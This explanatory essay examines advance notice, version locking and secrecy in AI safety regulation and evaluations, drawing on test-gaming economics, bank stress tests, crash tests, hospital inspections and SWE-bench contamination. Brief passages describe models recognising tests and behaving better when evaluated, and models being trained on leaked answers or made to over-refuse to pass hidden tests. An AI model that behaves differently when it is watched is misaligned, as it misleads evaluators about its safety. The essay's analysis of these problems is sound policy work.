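# Advance notice and version locking in AI safety requirements and evaluations

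## What can be fixed in advance, and who wants it fixed

Advance notice and version locking make AI safety rules more predictable for the companies that must follow them. Advance notice is the time between publishing a requirement or test and applying it. Version locking means judging a model by one fixed version of the rules or tests, even if a newer version has appeared. Either can exist without the other. A government gives notice without locking the version if it announces a law two years ahead but keeps rewriting the technical details until the last week. An evaluator that reveals a test on the morning it runs gives no advance notice, even if it locks the version by using the same test on every model for a year.

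Grandfathering exempts existing systems from a new requirement, either temporarily or permanently. A sunset date is when such an exemption, or an old version of a rule or test, stops being valid.

Developers tend to want advance notice and version locking because training a large model takes months, and a company that learns of a required safeguard in the final week may have no time to build it. Regulators and evaluators worry that models could gain abilities in that time that nobody had in mind when drafting the rule, and that a test every developer has studied for a year measures preparation as well as safety.

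### Four things that have versions

A promise not to change the rules is vague because four things can change, at different speeds, and different parties usually change them.

The legal duty is often written in broad terms, such as requiring companies to assess severe risks, reduce them, and keep people in control. A standard or code turns the duty into steps that an engineer can follow. The test set is the questions or tasks given to the model, and the test harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which an evaluator runs the model on them. The harness affects the score, since a model with ten attempts at a task will usually solve more than a model with one. The model also has versions, because companies save intermediate copies during training, train further, add filters, and often update a model after launch.

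Take an invented company that begins training a model in January and launches it in December.

| | January | December | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Assess and reduce severe risks | The same, plus a ban on generating intimate images of people without their consent | The legislature |
| Code | The company tests its own model | An outside evaluator must test it too | The code's drafters |
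| Test and harness | 100 hacking tasks, 50 steps allowed for each | 60 of the old tasks and 40 new ones, 200 steps allowed for each | The evaluator |
| Model | Plans for a text-only model | A model that also operates a computer | The company |

Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves more than half of the hacking tasks. In June, an early copy solves 41 of 100 on the old test. In November, the finished model solves 58 on the new one. To explain the 17-point increase, the evaluator runs the June copy on the new test, where it solves 52, so 11 points came from the change of test and 6 from the model. On the old test, the finished model solves 47, which is below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

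If the requirement is locked to the January test, the company doesn't have to add safeguards, but under the December test it does. The better choice depends on why the scores rose. If real attackers can give a model 200 steps, the old step limit made the test understate the danger. If the scores rose only because the 40 new tasks are easier, the rise is not evidence of danger, and the company can fairly object to being held to the December test.

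A lock also needs a date, and laws differ on which moment in a model's life matters. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a certain size. Much of EU law depends instead on "placing on the market", which is when a provider first makes a system or model available in the Union.

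The amended EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a later change to a system that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under that definition, an update that the provider foresaw and assessed beforehand does not count as a substantial modification.

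### Where the rules are written down

The EU AI Act supplies much of this subject's vocabulary. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The first track covers systems, meaning AI products with a particular use. The Act bans some practices outright, places few or no requirements on most systems, and reserves its strictest product rules for high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must meet requirements that include risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and must carry out a conformity assessment to show whether the system meets them.

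The second track covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, their providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and it must change the threshold when technology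 requires. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both tracks can apply to one product. For example, if a recruitment tool runs on a large language model, the tool's maker is responsible for the system and the model's developer for the model.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, fill in the technical details of the first track. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have set only essential requirements since 1985 and left the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ*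 on standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that a product it doubts does not conform. Companies may instead interpret the law for themselves, but then they lose that protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, lawmakers expect the standards to be updated when the state of the art changes, so the documents that offer companies the safest route to compliance will also have versions.

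For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent to a harmonised standard so far is the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Providers may use it to show that they meet their EU duties until a harmonised standard appears. Providers that do not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The code gives no presumption of conformity, so signatories get a clear way to show compliance but weaker legal protection than makers of high-risk systems would get from a cited standard.

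Companies also write rules for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and act on the results. Most promise that if a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will put certain safeguards in place or hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared twelve such policies. Nine had capability thresholds, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

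According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy proposal from Claude's developer, Anthropic, frameworks began as voluntary documents, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and New York law also requires publication. Each developer still sets its own thresholds and can change them. METR's 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's own framework, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1. A new version number alone reveals little about whether a revision is material, meaning that it changes what a commitment covers, what triggers it, how strongly it binds or what follows from it.

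### What each side stands to lose

The most obvious benefit of advance notice is time to build safeguards. To build a filter that catches disguised requests for help with a nerve agent, developers need to collect training data, try to break the filter, and fix the weaknesses they find. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the EU did so partly because companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

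The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the postponement, acknowledges that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies had long known what the duty was and when it would start, but they lacked the standards specifying what to build, and the long notice did little to make up for that.

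Locking also makes results comparable. If the test and harness stay the same, a regulator can compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's with another's, and attribute any difference in results to the models. The invented company above would have to run extra tests to make that comparison.

In 2026, the United States had no settled criteria for restricting frontier model releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company wanted "a more sustainable approach for future releases". The advocacy group ARI complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the administration was regularly blocking frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI was campaigning for published federal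 standards, so its "regularly" should be treated with some caution, but Altman's memo shows that at least one large developer was also dissatisfied with the arrangement.

Large developers are not the only ones who want to know the criteria. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Only participating companies were to see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so other companies, researchers and allied governments did not know what it contained. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI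 review framework is an incumbent advantage*, raised a concern about competition, because the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. These are all arguments for advance notice, and someone who accepts them could still want the rules to change often.

The public loses when rules or tests fall behind what models can do. The EU had to amend the AI Act to ban systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators cited technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. A strict lock on the original list of banned practices would have prevented this change. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, argues more generally that AI advances faster than policy. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could hardly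 produce a sensible line of code, and by 2026 they were producing most of the software at the leading AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act. He judged that early policy efforts were at least a year out of step. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in how AI is regulated, though here he was asking for binding rules on companies like his own.

He also described the opposite mistake, legislating too early. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The same argument counts against very long notice. If a regulator publishes a technical test two years before applying it, the test will reflect two-year-old knowledge when it takes effect.

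The timing of a change also determines who bears the burden. If a requirement changes late in development, the developer has to repeat tests or delay a launch, but if it changes too slowly, the harm can fall on people who had no part in the decision and may never learn that the model passed because the test was outdated.

### The subject and the questions

A regulator can ease some of this conflict by announcing what it will judge and withholding the exact questions. A driving examiner, for example, can publish the list of manoeuvres without publishing the route. An AI evaluator can likewise announce that it will test for help with cyberattacks and describe the scoring and the pass mark, but keep the tasks from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Test questions or tasks withheld for this reason are called held-out items.

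A developer that knows only the subject of a test has to build safeguards that work on questions it has not seen. If it also has the questions, it can teach the model those answers and little else. Magic, which develops coding models, used both kinds of test in its safety policy, setting thresholds on public and private benchmarks. METR quotes a clause that lets the company change the benchmarks and raise the threshold.

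If a test's subject is narrow enough, describing it nearly gives the questions away. Secrecy also disadvantages developers, because a developer that fails a hidden test cannot check whether a question was faulty or the harness broke, and has to trust the evaluator or a third party with access.

American policy in 2026 included two degrees of secrecy. The June executive order on frontier models used cyber capability as its trigger and measured it with a classified benchmark, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, so developers knew the subject of the test but not the tasks. The August framework was unpublished, so companies outside the process could not read even the criteria. Test questions are hidden to keep developers from training models on the answers, but that reason does not apply to a criterion such as "no substantial help with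 attacks on power grids", which a developer can only try to meet.

Holding back the questions does not prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test from the artificial setting or the style of the prompt, even if it has never seen the particular task, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

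## When announcing a test improves behaviour and when it invites gaming

A developer that knows exactly what an evaluator will test can fix those things and neglect the rest. If it knows nothing about the test, it may fix everything, or it may fix nothing because it thinks the evaluator is unlikely to find any particular fault. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when to expect each response.

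Lazear used speeding drivers as a metaphor. Suppose the police can patrol only a tenth of a road. If they announce which tenth, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep it secret, each driver weighs the time saved by speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. Drivers then slow down along the whole road if the fine is high, but if it is low they speed along all of it, including the stretch where an announcement would have slowed them down. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools, where teachers worry that pupils will learn only what is in the exam.

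### Ten hazards and two tests

In an invented AI example, a developer's model has ten hazards, such as giving useful help with nerve agents or with breaking into hospital computers. Fixing a hazard costs the developer c. The regulator can test only two hazards, and it fines the developer K for each tested hazard left unfixed. Assume for now that the developer cares only about money, all ten hazards cost the same to fix, and a fix always works.

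If the regulator announces the two hazards, the developer fixes both as long as K is greater than c. It leaves the other eight alone, because nobody will test them.

If the regulator draws two of the ten hazards at random and keeps the draw secret, each hazard has a two-in-ten chance of being tested. Leaving a hazard unfixed then costs the developer 0.2K on average, so a fix is worthwhile only if the penalty K is more than five times the cost of the fix, c. Since the ten hazards are alike, the developer fixes either all of them or none.

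The table gives the number of hazards that the developer fixes if each fix costs $1 million.

| Penalty for each failure | Regulator announces both hazards | Regulator secretly draws two from a published list of five | Regulator secretly draws two from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 million | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| $8 million | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With a $3 million penalty, a secret draw from all ten hazards leads the developer to fix nothing, because it expects to pay $6 million in penalties and fixing everything would cost $10 million. With an $8 million penalty, it would expect to pay $16 million, so it fixes everything. Keeping the test secret therefore works better than announcing it when penalties are strong, but worse when they are weak. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of a fix, neither policy achieves anything.

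The list of five is a compromise between the two. Each hazard on it has a two-in-five chance of being tested, so with a $3 million penalty, leaving one unfixed costs $1.2 million on average, slightly more than the fix. The regulator gets five hazards fixed with a penalty that would have achieved nothing if the tests were spread over all ten. A longer list needs a larger penalty, and at $3 million a list of six would leave the developer indifferent between fixing a hazard and risking the penalty. If the regulator could test four hazards instead of two, a penalty of more than two and a half times the cost of a fix would be enough to get all ten fixed.

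*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime can sometimes do best with random crackdowns, which are intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance. These crackdowns concentrate a limited deterrent in the same way as a shorter list.

Fixes also cost some developers more than others. Lazear concluded that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, and that a vaguer standard works better for able pupils. Suppose a fix costs one company $1 million and another $4 million, and the penalty for each unfixed hazard the regulator finds is $8 million. If the regulator secretly picks two of the ten hazards to test, leaving a hazard unfixed costs $1.6 million on average, so the first company fixes all ten and the second fixes none. If the regulator announces which two it will test,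 each company fixes those two.

Secrecy produces more fixes in total, ten compared with four, but it leaves the second company's model with every hazard it started with. The ten fixes are still better if damage grows steadily with the number of unfixed hazards. But if one badly protected model is enough for a catastrophe, the regulator may prefer to announce the two worst hazards so that both companies fix them. The regulator may also prefer to announce a hazard that is unusually expensive to fix, since a company facing a secret draw will skip that one first.

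### Where the model fits AI badly

In Lazear's model, the only way to pass is to do the work. A driver who slows down for a patrol is driving slowly. But an AI developer that has the exact questions may be able to pass more cheaply by training the model on the answers. If that costs $100,000 and a real fix costs $1 million, the developer in the example passes an announced test without fixing anything, and the twos in the table become zeros. Held-out items make this harder as long as they stay hidden.

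The developer in the example also knows the penalty and the chance of a test. American developers in 2026, faced with unpublished criteria, often knew neither. A company that underestimates the chance of a test may fix nothing, even though the true penalty would justify fixing everything.

A regulator may delay a whole release instead of charging for each hazard, but this changes the developer's calculation less than one might expect. Suppose failing either test costs the developer B in lost sales. It fixes two announced hazards if B is greater than 2c, and under a secret draw it fixes all ten if B is greater than 10c. Fixing only some of them is a poor option, since a developer that fixes five of the ten has only a two-in-nine chance of passing both tests. For a frontier company, weeks of lost sales probably cost much more than ten safeguards. That favours secrecy, provided the company believes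 the regulator would really delay the release.

Another assumption is that someone can list all ten hazards. Nobody has the full list for a new model, and a regulator can't test for a hazard it has never thought of. The threat of a secret test may still push a developer to search for unlisted hazards, but only if the developer expects the evaluator to search for them too.

The example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that each hazard needs a separate fix. Suppose one general safeguard, such as better training in refusing dangerous requests, covers all ten hazards for $1.5 million. A developer facing two announced tests would choose it over two separate fixes costing $2 million in total, and the regulator would lose nothing by announcing the tests. Developers may also fix untested hazards because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, or because they don't want to hurt anyone.

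### Bank stress tests

A bank can nearly always make itself look safer by lending less, but a country's economy suffers if its banks stop lending. Lazear's model is therefore too simple for banks, because it counts every extra fix as an improvement.

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests how large banks would cope with a hypothetical recession. It writes a scenario, such as a jump in unemployment and a fall in house prices, and uses statistical models to estimate each bank's losses, revenue and remaining capital, which absorbs losses. The results help set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. The scenario is like the questions in an exam and the models are like the marking scheme, and the Federal Reserve has to decide how much of each to publish.

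*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) found that publishing the models used in bank stress tests leads to gaming, but that keeping them secret can make banks invest too little in things that benefit society, because they fear failing the test.

Suppose a recession would wipe out 8% of the value of both hotel loans and farm loans, but the central bank's model estimates 3% for hotels and 12% for farms. If the central bank publishes the model, banks move money into hotel loans, which look safer than they are, and end up with too little capital for the risk. If it keeps the model secret, a bank knows only that either estimate could be far too high. A bank that could survive a loss of 8% but would fail the test at 12% may cut back on both, and some farmers and hotel owners go without loans that were worth making.

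A regulator can reduce this excess caution by making the secret test easier, so that a bank can still pass after an unlucky estimate, but some banks that hold too little capital will then pass too. Leitner and Williams showed that some disclosure may still be better even when the regulator can set the difficulty, for instance if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. In an earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017) found that full secrecy is the wrong policy if the regulator can choose the pass mark but is sufficiently uncertain about the banks.

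A similar problem could arise with a secret test of how models handle dangerous biology questions. A developer that doesn't know where the evaluator draws the line between dangerous and ordinary questions may train its model to refuse both. The model would then pass the test but refuse to explain to a nursing student how a toxin affects the body. Publishing examples from each side of the line would reduce this excess caution without revealing the test questions, although a developer could then focus on the kinds of examples that were published.

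The Federal Reserve now discloses much more about its stress-test models than it used to. Until 2018 it described them only in broad terms, according to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of Leitner and Williams' work on a Duke University site. In 2019 it began publishing more about certain equations and key variables, and showing how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal them fully. The Federal Reserve (2019) presented the change as a way to improve public understanding while keeping its ability to test banks independently.

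That compromise did not satisfy the banks. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on greater transparency and on making the capital requirements less volatile. It gave changes in administrative law as a reason in *Due to evolving legal landscape*. Industry groups sued the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they argued that the models were opaque and produced volatile results.

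The Federal Reserve issued two proposals on 24 October 2025, summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The first sought public comment on its stress test models and on changes to the framework for designing scenarios. It would also set up a process for public comment on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models. The second sought comment on the scenarios for the 2026 test. Banks would thus learn much more about how the test is scored, and would see the proposed scenarios early enough to contest them.

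While the comments came in, the Federal Reserve largely kept to the old version as a temporary version lock. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) used the June 2025 methodology for the 2026 test, to keep the process orderly while the public examined the proposed models. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the scenarios with few changes and froze the existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account.

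Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the large banks' combined capital fell by less in that summer's test than in any year since a reform in 2020. This result doesn't show whether the banks gamed the test. They may have become safer, the scenario may have been milder for them, and with the buffers frozen they had little to gain from preparing for this particular test.

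The Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bao (鲍) gives the fullest account in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will ask for comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment. Banks with large trading operations will face two versions of a sudden market shock each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

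The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of the capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone probably accounts for a good part of that reduction, and it reveals nothing to banks about the models. A regulator mainly worried about unstable results could therefore average them and keep its scoring method secret.

The other arguments for disclosure concern fairness and error. Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, argued in a statement in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) that firms should face clear rules and that the public should be able to scrutinise how a regulator sets capital requirements. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that outsiders can't check the accuracy of confidential models. He used data from the 2008 crisis to show how an inaccurate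 confidential model could lead banks to misallocate resources at considerable cost. The same objection applies to hidden AI tests.

Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the stress test and with it the banks' resilience, according to Bao. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow and wants the Federal Reserve to stop using it to set capital requirements. Under his proposal, supervisors would instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. The argument for letting banks see a test in advance is weaker if failing it does not automatically cost them money.

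Nobody has results yet that could settle the dispute. Banks have not been through a full cycle under the new rules, and it might take years, or a real recession, to notice a shift towards assets whose risks the models underestimate. Leitner and Williams give good reasons to expect some gaming, but their theory gives no estimate of how much, and whether Barr is right depends on the size of the effect.

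### The passenger side of the car

Crash tests provide more direct evidence, because engineers can compare a part that carmakers knew would be tested with a nearly identical part that they knew would not. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, introduced its "small overlap" test. A car travels at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that overlaps only the outer quarter of its front, which imitates hitting a tree or clipping another vehicle. Such crashes are dangerous because the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs it.

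IIHS always ran the test on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good". IIHS next took seven small SUVs rated good on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one performed at a good level, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

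In the worst of them, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. In the 2014 Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. The left and right structures of these two models were visibly different. Two others looked symmetrical but were also much weaker on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side. The remaining three had similar structures on both sides.

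Seven vehicles are a small sample. IIHS had also chosen them for their good driver-side ratings and had no passenger-side results from before 2012, so nobody can say how much of the gap the test created. Cars are also never quite symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side. But another IIHS test makes the incentive a more convincing explanation. In this older, easier test, the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Many of these models sell worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run a similar test on the other side, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

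IIHS had deliberately accepted some of this imbalance. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged carmakers to work on the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The driver's side matters more because many cars on the road carry no passenger. In terms of the ten-hazard example, IIHS announced the most important hazard and carmakers fixed it.

IIHS already chose the driver's or the passenger's side at random for its roof-strength test, so that carmakers had to reinforce both, as Mays reported for Cars.com. With only two sides, each has a one-in-two chance of being tested, so the penalty for a bad rating only has to exceed twice the cost of the reinforcement. If an evaluator tests only two of ten hazards, the penalty must be much larger because each hazard is less likely to be tested.

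When IIHS tested passenger-side protection in the small overlap crash in 2016, only one of seven small SUVs did well enough for a good rating. IIHS published the results with a warning that passenger-side ratings might follow, and in 2017 it made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition for its highest award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that, of the first 13 cars rated, ten were good on the passenger's side, one was acceptable and two were marginal. Midsize cars can't be compared cleanly with the earlier SUVs, but Becky Mueller, the engineer in charge, thought that some manufacturers had clearly acted on the warning, since many of the cars had improved passenger airbags. The following April, FenderBender (2018) reported good passenger-side ratings for five of seven small SUVs, compared with the one of seven in 2016.

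IIHS let carmakers run some of the new passenger-side tests themselves. If a model had a good driver-side rating, its maker could send in video and data from its own crash test, and IIHS audited some of these submissions. This let IIHS rate more cars than it could afford to crash, even though the carmakers knew the full procedure, including the speed and the barrier.

The published test also made cars safer in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a study of frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 that adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver age and sex. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, but the 5% reduction was not statistically significant, according to the study's summary,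 *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. About 10% of vehicles earned a good rating when the programme started, and by 2023 nearly all did, on both the driver and passenger sides.

IIHS was evaluating its own test, and safer cars may differ from others in ways that the adjustment missed. But the study counted all frontal crashes, because federal data don't identify small overlap ones, so the benefit in the crashes that the test imitates could well be larger. Announcing the test didn't lead carmakers to game it without improving safety, mainly because a car can't pass unless it protects the dummy. An AI model could pass a published set of questions without being any safer.

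### Inspections with and without warning

Hospitals usually know the standards inspectors will apply, but inspectors can keep the date of a visit secret. In many countries they announce it 6 to 12 months ahead, which gives a hospital time to improve but also to stage compliance for the visit. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006.

In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patient outcomes for 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with those for 1,462,339 admissions in the three weeks before and after. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, and were admitted to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Because the inspectors came unannounced, the two groups of patients should have been similar, and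 their measured characteristics were similar.

Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death fewer for every 830 admissions. This difference was larger than 99.5% of those produced by shuffling the inspection dates 1,000 times. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks, and the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

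The effect went away when the inspectors left, so the threat of a surprise visit had not kept hospitals fully alert all year. Lazear's model offers a plausible explanation. In an ordinary week, an inspection was too unlikely to justify the effort, but once the inspectors had arrived, it was certain. In the Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett similarly compared the effect to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer ahead. An unannounced visit prevents months of preparation, but the staff still know about the inspection once it has begun.

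Barnett and colleagues compared weeks with and without inspectors, but had no group of hospitals with announced visits. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish experiment that included such a group. The researchers invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and had reason to expect the inspection in the two days before that meeting. The inspectors visited the announced group when expected and the unannounced group about three months early.

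Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable measurements. The announced hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of them, and the unannounced hospitals in 96.0%. The difference of 0.6 percentage points was in the expected direction but could easily have arisen by chance (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher for the unannounced group, P = 0.54). Before the trial, the researchers expected surprise visits to double the share of shortfalls from 5% to 10%. The confidence interval rules out an effect that large, but not one of a point or two. Results varied more between hospitals than the researchers had planned for, which made the estimate less precise.

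The researchers had agreed that the trial's results would stay unpublished and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers in the announced group had no formal reason to prepare. This corresponds to a penalty close to zero in the ten-hazard example, where announced and secret tests produce the same behaviour if the penalty is zero. The trial is therefore weak evidence about inspections that can cost a hospital its accreditation or its reputation. Danish hospitals in both groups still met nearly all the standards without a penalty in prospect. Denmark's accreditation system already had mild consequences and a fairly low threshold, and most of its hospitals are public.

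By contrast, an Australian pilot found that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold at short notice than at their previous inspection, according to Ehlers and colleagues. They cite it as the only earlier study to compare the two kinds of visit directly. Organisations were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap could come from changes between the two inspections.

The car and hospital results also differ on whether attention to a test spreads to things outside it. Carmakers strengthened one side of the car and often left the other alone. In the American hospitals fewer patients died, but Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in hospital-acquired infections or in the other safety measures they examined. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that they suggested doctors and nurses were more vigilant in general. A carmaker can add metal on the left only, whereas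 a nurse who is more alert because an inspector is on the ward will probably notice problems that are not on the inspector's list. The ten-hazard example has the same difference between separate fixes and a general safeguard. A filter trained to catch requests about one nerve agent is more like the metal on the left, so testing for that agent in public would give little evidence of how well the filter catches requests about a different agent.

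None of these studies combines random assignment with real consequences, and Australia may have lost the chance to run a study that does. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the protocol for a new study, explains that after a further trial in 2017 the country made short-notice inspections (for example, with 48 hours' warning) mandatory for all its hospitals. No Australian hospitals with long notice are therefore left for comparison.

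## How AI safety tests lose their value and how they are renewed

Tests of AI models lose their value much sooner than car crash tests do. Test questions get into training data, developers tune models to the tests, and models improve until the best ones all score near the top. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it.

The two best-documented recent cases are capability tests, which measure what a model can do, rather than safety tests, which measure whether a model behaves well or whether its safeguards hold. Capability tests still matter for safety rules because frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI tracks how well its models program on their own as part of its framework, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

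### Leaked questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a fix. Automatic checks that the model can't see then test whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had removed faulty tasks from an older set. Developers soon quoted their scores on it at most big launches. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

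It gave two reasons. The first was that the marking was often wrong. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task, for instance, required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. In another 26, the checks covered features missing from the description.

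The second reason was contamination, meaning that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The bug reports and their repairs are public, and many companies train on the projects they come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in 15-turn conversations. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number.

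Contamination and faulty marking make each other worse. A programmer who has never seen the original repair is unlikely to guess the name "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the repair will use it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled roughly which software version had introduced a setting that the checks required but the description did not mention.

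The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the set. If nobody could solve them without having seen the answers, the highest honest score would be about 84%. By April 2026 the best score was 93.9%, according to a co-creator of the benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's decision. A model with that score must have solved at least around 50 of the faulty tasks. Some of those could be lucky guesses, since OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but scores at the top of the scale are probably a poor measure of programming skill. The co-creator agreed that the test was saturated but added that anyone below 93.9% still had room to improve.

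OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop a test on which its rival Anthropic would soon hold the top score. But it published examples of what the models, including its own, had memorized, and the research group Epoch AI shares its doubts. Brand and Denain's review for Epoch AI rated the contamination risk as high, and the group's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the share that OpenAI's audit implies.

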